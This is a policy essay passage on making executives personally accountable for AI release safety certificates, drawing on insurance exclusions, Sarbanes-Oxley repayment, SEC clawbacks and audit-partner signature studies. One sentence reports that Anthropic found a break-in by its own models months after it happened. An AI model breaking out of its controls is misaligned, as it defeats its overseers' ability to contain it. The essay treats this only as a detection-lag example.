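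Delaying the exclusion also protects innocent executives, who might run out of money before trial if an insurer could stop paying as soon as someone alleged fraud. Delaware's rule for captive insurers also prevents one person's conduct from counting against another, so if the chief executive lied but the head of testing signed honestly, the head of testing stays covered.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

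Some insurers have begun to exclude claims related to AI. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including directors and officers (D&O) insurance, and National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* (2025) reproduces it in full. The exclusion removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It also removes coverage for claims over statements about AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and inadequate policies or training on AI.

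A false release certificate would fall under several of these clauses because it is a statement about AI, an AI law requires it, and the product it covers is AI. The exclusion would remove only one type of claim from a bank's or retailer's policy, but it would remove most of the claims that a frontier developer's policy was supposed to cover.

It is less clear how many D&O policies contain such wording. Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* lists AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the insurers that have developed provisions restricting cover for AI claims. Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (May 2026) said that not all insurers had adopted the exclusions but that policyholders should expect them to become more standard. Crawford represents the policyholders' side, but the insurance press describes the same trend. Jergler's *Insurer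 Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (August 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk.

Much of this activity concerns the company's insurance, not the signer's. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in 2026, according to Jones Day (2026). It applies to general liability policies, which cover a business for injury or damage it causes to others. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability cover. A hospital's claim against the developer might then be uninsured even though the chief executive's own cover had not changed.

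A well-funded developer can work around the exclusions by indemnifying its officers itself or by setting up a captive insurer, which the law firm Fenwick suggests for gaps in the commercial market. Munich Re and the startup Armilla, which works with Lloyd's, also offer specialist AI insurance. The exclusions are more dangerous for an executive at a small developer, because if an accident bankrupts the company, it cannot pay the executive's lawyers, and an insurer with an absolute exclusion will not.

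### Repayment under section 304

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act takes money directly from executives. The chief executive and finance chief can have to repay the company a year's bonuses, share-based pay and profits from selling shares. The year starts when the company first publishes the false figures.

In the ruling that dealt with false certificates, the appeals court also held that section 304 applies whether the officers or other people at the company were at fault, according to Justia's *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). A chief executive whose staff invented sales without the chief executive's knowledge could still lose a year's bonus. This gives chief executives a reason to look for fraud by others, which a penalty for knowing falsehoods does not.

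Another appeals court dealt with indemnification in *Cohen v. Viray*. The share price of DHB Industries, a body armour maker, collapsed in 2005 after revelations that its armour contained a material that deteriorated quickly. Shareholders sued, and DHB agreed to a settlement that released its former chief executive, David Brooks, and its former finance chief, Dawn Schlegel, from liability to the company under section 304. DHB also agreed to reimburse them for anything they had to pay it if a third party won a section 304 case against them. In October 2007, the company corrected almost three years of accounts, and the SEC sued Brooks for $186 million.

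The government objected to the settlement. DHB and the others offered to add that nothing in it would limit the government's power to seek fines or restitution, but Brooks would accept this only if the indemnity stayed in force. A lower court approved the deal. The Second Circuit threw out that approval in *In re: DHB Industries* (2010) because the two officers could have passed the SEC's claim on to the company and "would suffer no penalty at all". Only the SEC, not a private agreement, can excuse an officer from section 304.

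The decision did not mention insurance policies, but McGuireWoods' *2nd Circuit Rules that Companies May Not Indemnify Executives for SOX 304* (2010) pointed out that the court's reasoning could extend to them. The court also held that shareholders cannot sue under section 304, so the officers keep the money if the SEC does not bring a case.

The DHB case also shows why section 304 would do little for AI safety. The company had sold defective body armour, but section 304 applied only because its accounts were misstated. Under section 304, a chief executive who falsely certified an AI model would keep every bonus as long as the company's accounts were right. Lawmakers would need to write a separate trigger, such as a finding that the certificate was materially false.

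### The SEC's clawback rule

The SEC's rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022, requires listed companies to have a clawback policy for recovering pay. Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2023), a company that must correct its accounts because of a material error has to recover the excess part of any bonus or similar pay that its executive officers received in the previous three financial years. If an executive earned a $4 million bonus based on reported profits, but the corrected profits would have earned only $2.5 million, the executive must repay $1.5 million, calculated before tax.

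The rule covers more people than section 304 and does not require misconduct, so an honest mistake by a junior accountant is enough to trigger it. But it is closer to correcting a payment than to punishing anyone, because it takes only the excess pay, while section 304 takes the whole year's bonus and the profits from selling shares.

A company can decline to claw back pay only in narrow cases, mainly when paying outsiders to enforce the clawback would cost more than the amount to be recovered. The SEC explained in the Federal Register that if companies had more discretion, boards might avoid pursuing their colleagues and executives might expect to profit from some errors.

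Companies also may not indemnify executives against a clawback. The SEC reads this as a ban on paying the premiums for an executive's insurance, though executives may buy a policy with their own money. National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) objects that the rule's text never mentions insurance. Lawyers have also asked whether a company can pay an executive's legal costs in a clawback dispute, and one quoted in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2023) thinks the ban covers those too. An AI law could avoid both arguments by stating whether the company may pay an executive's fines, insurance premiums and legal costs.

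A similar rule for AI could recover the pay an executive received for releasing a model on time. If a chief executive earned a $5 million bonus for a launch and the safety certificate turned out to be materially false, the company would have to take back the bonus, even if the chief executive had signed honestly. The executive would lose only a reward for a launch that should have waited, though honest signers might still find this unfair.

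### Deferred pay and penalties that nobody else can pay

A clawback recovers money that the executive has already received and may have spent or paid tax on. Deferred pay avoids this problem because the company holds back part of a bonus for several years and cancels it if the certificate turns out to be false. Companies and their advisers told the SEC that deducting what an executive owes from pay not yet received would be quicker and carry less risk of litigation.

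The company has to defer the bonus long enough for problems to appear. Anthropic found one break-in by its models about seven months after it happened, and an outside audit might not look at a release until the following year. Three years, the period in the SEC's rule, would cover both. If the company defers the bonus as shares and a fast launch raises their price, the executive has another reason to launch early.

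The UK takes a more direct approach by banning insurance against regulatory fines. Carlos Abarca, TSB's former technology chief, was fined £81,620. If a policy could have covered 90% of his fine, the regulator would have had to fine him about £816,000 for him to lose the same amount. A modest fine that the signer must pay can therefore deter more than a much larger one that an insurer mostly covers.

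Insurance can pay for lawyers to fight a prison sentence, such as the 20-year maximum under section 906, or a ban from running public companies, but the signer must still serve any sentence or ban imposed. A ban can also cost the signer more than most fines. An executive who earns $10 million a year and cannot work as an officer for five years could lose up to $50 million. Bans are less of a deterrent to someone who is already rich and about to retire.

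### What a false certificate costs the signer

A simple formula combines these protections and penalties:

expected personal cost = chance of detection × chance of liability × uninsured share × loss

The chance of liability is the chance that a court or regulator holds the signer liable after someone finds the false statement. The uninsured share is the part of the loss that neither the company nor an insurer pays.

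The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone discovers the false certificate, a 30% chance that the chief executive is then liable, and a loss of $20 million. Without any cover, the expected cost is

0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × $20 million = $1.2 million.

If the company or its insurer covers 90%, it falls to

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $20 million = $120,000.

Suppose the chief executive gains $5 million in bonuses and share value by releasing the model on time. Someone who cared only about money would sign falsely with or without cover. To offset the gain, the potential loss would have to be about $83 million without cover, or $833 million with 90% cover.

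The difference between $1.2 million and $120,000 matters more when the problem is quick to fix. If repeating the failed evaluation would delay the launch by a week and cost the chief executive $500,000, they would be better off waiting if they had no cover, but not if they had it. Many of the faults that certification is meant to catch, such as a skipped test or a monitor that nobody switched on, are quick to fix.

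Changing one number at a time shows which reforms would help most.

| Arrangement | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|
| No cover | $1.2 million |
| 90% covered | $120,000 |
| No cover, and the company also recovers the $5 million gain | $1.5 million |
| No cover, with a 90% chance of detection | $5.4 million |
| 90% covered, with a 90% chance of detection | $540,000 |

Recovering the gain adds only $300,000 to the expected loss, because the chief executive keeps the $5 million unless someone discovers the falsehood and establishes liability, which happens 6% of the time. A clawback that only takes back the reward can never make a false certificate unprofitable on average without a further penalty. Better detection is the only single change in the table that makes honesty more profitable than lying, and it would depend on measures such as preserved test logs, protected whistleblowers and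 outside evaluators. But an insurance policy covering 90% of the loss would more than cancel the benefit.

The formula leaves out risk aversion: most people fear a 6% chance of losing $20 million more than the expected loss suggests. It also leaves out any concern an executive may have for their reputation or for the people a model could hurt. The four numbers are also connected. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, a signer is less likely to be liable, but one who is found in a final court ruling to have lied should get little help from the company or an insurer. The 90% figure is more realistic for a careless executive, or for a dishonest one who settles.

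### Personal wealth and the cost of a catastrophe

No individual could pay for a catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. An executive with $100 million could pay for less than 0.1% of the hurricane damage. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the damages they owe, and Friedman argues that every AI company would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster.

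This limits deterrence as well as compensation. If releasing a model early adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster on the scale of Katrina, the expected cost to society is $12.5 million. For a chief executive who owns $20 million and would lose all of it in such a disaster, the expected cost is $2,000. Raising the damages would not increase that amount, because the executive has no more money to lose.

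Personal penalties would therefore work better if they applied to false certificates rather than disasters. Investigators can find a skipped test in the records of a model that has never hurt anyone, so the chance of a penalty can be far higher than 1 in 10,000. California's SB 53 already penalises companies for false statements without requiring any harm. A penalty for individuals could work the same way and be set at an amount an executive can pay.

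Victims would still need compensation from someone else. Friedman proposes that if one frontier company causes a catastrophe that it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest, in shares that reflect how risky each is. A company that might have to pay for a rival's mistakes would have a reason to watch that rival. But a company might also take more risks if others share the cost, so Friedman considers making the responsible company exhaust its own money first. The scheme could help pay for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but a pandemic might bankrupt the whole industry. It also depends on courts finding the company that caused the catastrophe liable, which could take years.

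### Whether harsh exposure drives away careful people

The main objection to personal exposure is that harsh penalties, like a certification worded too demandingly, could drive away careful people and leave the job to overconfident ones. A candidate who sees how many things could go wrong with a frontier model may turn down a job in which they could lose their house over one mistake.

Companies made a milder version of this argument about rule 10D-1. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay, told the SEC that a ban on indemnification could make it harder for public companies to hire executives. The SEC refused to count the effect on hiring among the costs that could excuse a company from recovering pay, because it was hard to measure and, as one commenter had noted, easy to exaggerate. Companies do have an interest in exaggerating the effect, but it could still be large. Experience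 with accounting rules also may not carry over to AI, where the signer understands much less about what could go wrong.

The objection is strongest against penalties for honest mistakes, because honesty does not protect a candidate from them, and weak against penalties for knowing falsehoods, which careful people can avoid by refusing to sign. A law could therefore let the company pay for a signer's defence, and make the signer repay the money if a court finally finds that they lied. It could also forbid the company and its insurers to pay any fine, but keep the fine for carelessness modest, on the scale of Abarca's, which is enough to notice but should not ruin anyone.

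Companies could also raise salaries to attract people to the post, which would preserve the executive's incentive to certify accurately. An executive who receives an extra $1 million a year for taking the risk gets it whether the certificate is true or false, and still has to pay the fine if it is false. Indemnification pays only when something has gone wrong, so it removes the executive's reason to prevent the problem.

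## Studies of whether signing changes conduct

An executive who would have to pay a fine personally has a reason to check before signing. Outsiders rarely see whether executives check more, so researchers have instead studied share prices and company accounts, and run small experiments on honesty. Most of the better-designed studies find that signing has little or no effect, but none covers anything as rare as the catastrophes that frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

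### Share prices after the 2002 certificates

In 2002 the SEC ordered company officers to swear to their companies' accounts, which let researchers test whether investors valued the sworn statements. If a statement made a company's accounts more believable, the company's share price should have risen when its officers filed it.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the 688 companies that had to certify by August 14 and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react when companies certified, and the prices of companies that had not certified did not react just after the deadline. Haslem told Yeager (*FSU researcher*, 2007) that the market had already worked out which companies were good or bad.

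Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, got a different result for 40 bank-owning companies, all of which certified on time. Hirtle estimated how each share normally moved with an index of bank shares and treated any further movement as a reaction. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could have been chance. The first two banks to certify, on July 31, gained more than 2%. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors now expected them to follow. Adding that day's gain to the gain on each bank's own certification day gave a total of 0.85% to 1%. The next 25 largest banking companies, which the order did not cover, showed no significant rise, so general good news about banks is an unlikely explanation.

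Hirtle thinks the banks reacted differently because outsiders find them unusually hard to judge. Loans are difficult to value, and a bank can change its trading positions quickly. The gains tended to be larger at banks with more of these assets. Sample size also matters. If 40 banks each gained 0.9% and the other 648 companies gained nothing, the average gain across all 688 would be only 0.05%, which is too small to notice.

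Other researchers dispute the finding that certification had no market effect. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that companies whose officers certified had positive abnormal returns on average. Griffin and Lont (2003) measured how far prices moved in either direction and found larger movements than around the same companies' earlier filings. They attributed this to uncertainty about what the new rules would cost. They also criticised Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem for including the days around certification in the measure of normal movement, which made a reaction harder to detect.

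Whoever is right, share prices are weak evidence about conduct. A price can rise because investors trust an executive who has checked nothing, or stay flat because they already expected careful checks. The order also covered annual reports that companies had already filed, so a chief executive could recheck the figures but not redo the year's work. Share prices would be even weaker evidence about AI catastrophes, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

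*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their reported earnings. But executives with honest accounts have less to fear from certifying, so companies that were already honest may have been more likely to certify.

### Audit partners who sign or are named

Rules for audit partners, the senior accountants who lead company audits, provide the closest natural experiment. These partners were already doing the same job when governments began requiring them to sign in their own names or be publicly identified, so researchers could compare audits before and after the change.

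Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so most of these studies use signs of it in the accounts. A common sign is the size of "discretionary accruals", which are accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, that managers can adjust to make the results look better.

In the UK, partners had to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. They found that audit quality improved and fees rose. But Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, point out that other requirements of the same Companies Act and the 2008 financial crisis could have affected the British results.

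The Netherlands also began requiring audit partners to sign personally. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits from before and after the change with each other and with British audits in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*. They found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality. Their tests suggested that the study would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

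The United States chose a weaker rule. Since January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a form filed with the PCAOB, the audit regulator, within 35 days of the audit report. The partner still signs only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a member of the PCAOB's board, had wanted partners to sign the report in their own names and accepted the form as a compromise.

In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham and colleagues studied the rule's first months. A simple comparison with the year before suggested that some aspects of audit quality had improved. The researchers then compared affected companies with two groups that the rule should not have affected: companies that had already identified their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and companies that had received their audit reports just before the rule began. Relative to these groups, eight of the nine measures of quality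 showed no significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first group but not the second.

There can be a real effect even when a result isn't statistically significant, so the researchers also checked how large an effect their data allowed. Carcello and Li had estimated that discretionary accruals in Britain fell by about 4% of a company's assets. The American data were consistent with anything from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 1.4%, so an effect as large as the British one is unlikely.

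One year may be too short for a partner's habits to change. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) looked at up to three years before and after the American rule and concluded that the rule probably improved audits. However, that conclusion rests mainly on analysis of American data alone, and the study found no significant effect when it used British companies for comparison.

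Canada tried three ways of identifying partners over ten years: a permit number in the audit report, the American form, and the partner's name in the report. Each rule applied to a different group of companies, so Bédard and colleagues could compare Canadian companies with one another. Three of their 32 main results showed a statistically significant improvement, while chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold.

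| Study | What the rule added | Effect on audit quality |
|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li (UK) | A personal signature on a public report | Improvement |
| Blay and colleagues (Netherlands) | A personal signature on a public report | No substantial change |
| Cunningham and colleagues (US) | A public name on a separate form | Little or no change |
| Bédard and colleagues (Canada) | A permit number, a name on a form, or a name in the report | Little or no change |

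If signing mattered more than being named, the signature rules should have had larger effects than the naming rules. The British result fits that prediction, but the Dutch one does not. Both signature rules also made the partner's name public, so even the British improvement might have come from publicity. To isolate the effect of signing, a study would need partners who sign something the public never sees. Most employees who sign sub-certificates are in that position, and we can learn little about them from these results.

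Personal accountability may even backfire. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (2019) cites a finding by Cianci and colleagues that partners made more aggressive judgements about write-downs (cuts to an asset's recorded value) under either kind of rule. In auditing, "aggressive" usually means more favourable to the client.

Putting a partner's pay at risk seems to change behaviour more. *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, studied a Dutch rule that allowed clawbacks from audit partners. The partners took on fewer and less risky clients, issued more opinions with reservations, and at first spent longer on each audit. But there was little evidence that audits improved. Fees and partners' incomes rose, and some clients moved to less competent auditors. An AI law that exposed outside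 assessors to heavy penalties could have a similar result, because the best assessors might avoid the developers that most needed checking.

### What audit studies can show about rare disasters

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one more source of pressure may have had little effect on American audit partners, who already faced lawsuits, inspections and personal sanctions. Executives at AI developers face much less such pressure, so a signature could affect them more.

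The audit studies measure common, modest faults. If personal signatures halved the number of frauds on Enron's scale, from two in every 10,000 audits to one, the expected number in a study of 3,000 companies would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. No statistical test could detect that difference. A rule could therefore prevent half of all disasters and still appear to have no effect in such studies. It could also improve routine work, as the British rule may have done, without preventing any disasters.

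These studies are more useful for judging whether signatures would reduce ordinary lapses, such as a skipped evaluation. Based on the audit evidence, signatures would probably reduce even these lapses only slightly.

### Experiments on signing and honesty

Supporters of certification sometimes cite a 2012 study in which Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a promise to tell the truth at the top of a form than if they signed at the bottom. *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence* describes a laboratory setting, where people who signed first claimed less income and lower travel expenses. It also describes a field study, where car insurance customers who signed first reported driving more miles, which would raise their premiums.

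Later experiments did not support the 2012 finding that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the beginning rather than at the end. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five of the original researchers, found no effect in five related experiments. They also found none when they repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a large sample and a plan published in advance. In 2021, the journal retracted the 2012 paper after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated its insurance data.

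The failed replications show that moving the signature to the top of the form probably doesn't help. They do not show that signing is useless, since people who sign at the bottom are still signing. Testing whether a signature matters at all requires comparing people who sign with people who don't.

*Collective Honesty?* made that comparison with 43 people, who reported how many puzzles they had solved. Two of the 20 who signed exaggerated their scores, compared with nine of the 23 who did not sign. The difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.039), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. If one more signer had exaggerated, the p-value would have been about 0.10, which most researchers would not count as significant.

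Larger studies suggest a modest benefit. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven experiments with plans published in advance, and concludes that a written commitment to behave honestly might reduce dishonesty slightly. It adds that effects in this field are probably smaller than earlier research suggested.

All these experiments involve people who know the truth and are tempted to misreport it, whereas a chief executive who avoids asking about a failed evaluation doesn't know the truth and would rather not find out. They also involve small sums, no lawyers and little or no risk of punishment. The experiments give some support to having executives promise in writing to report test results honestly, but they don't show whether an executive would look harder for a danger that nobody had noticed.

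### Evaluations of the Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a closer match for an AI law in one respect, because it penalises managers who were careless as well as those who lied. The evidence that it works comes mostly from the firms it covers. The PRA surveyed and interviewed banks and insurers for a 2020 evaluation, and a large majority said the regime had improved behaviour. In 2019, the FCA reviewed how banks had applied the rules and found that they had made a serious effort but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

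Firms have reasons to give their regulator a flattering account, and a manager who has just spent a year setting up new procedures may sincerely believe they work. Some firms later told the Treasury that part of the regime had become a formality, a claim that also served their interests.

Banks joined the regime more than two years before most insurers, so a better test could compare rule breaches or serious computer failures at banks and insurers during those years. The regulators' reviews did not make this comparison. It would have been more informative about failures like TSB's botched migration than about another financial crisis, because computer failures are far more common.

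### Accountability for results or for method

A law can hold a signer accountable for the outcome of a decision or for how the signer reached it. Early psychological studies favoured accountability for method. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people judged better when they expected to explain how they had reached their answers, but not when they expected others to judge only the results.

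In a 1999 review of the wider research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people expect questions from a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People also tend to consider more evidence if they learn before making a decision that they must answer for it, while those who learn afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. An executive who doesn't have to sign until weeks after a release might therefore spend that time building a defence, unless they had prepared for the signature before the release.

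Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that accountability can make auditors more cautious and lead them to do more checks, without necessarily making the audit more effective. An AI developer might similarly run hundreds of easy evaluations that reveal nothing new.

In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a larger experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Those accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time, which complicates the case for judging people on their method. But people who had to explain their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast. Combining the two kinds of accountability gave some of the benefits of each.

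The forecasters learned fairly soon whether they had been right, but an executive who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year will probably never find out. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost certain if that estimate were correct, but would also have a 90% chance if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year. Results can't be used to check that kind of judgement, so a law would have to rely mostly on the signer's method.

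The regulator could still judge signers by results for more common events. Before a release, for example, the executive could predict how many serious ways outside testers will find to get around the safeguards in the first three months. The regulator could compare the prediction with the count and publish the signer's record over several releases. A signer who was repeatedly too optimistic would deserve less trust on the larger risks too, although a good record on common failures might not show good judgment about rare ones.
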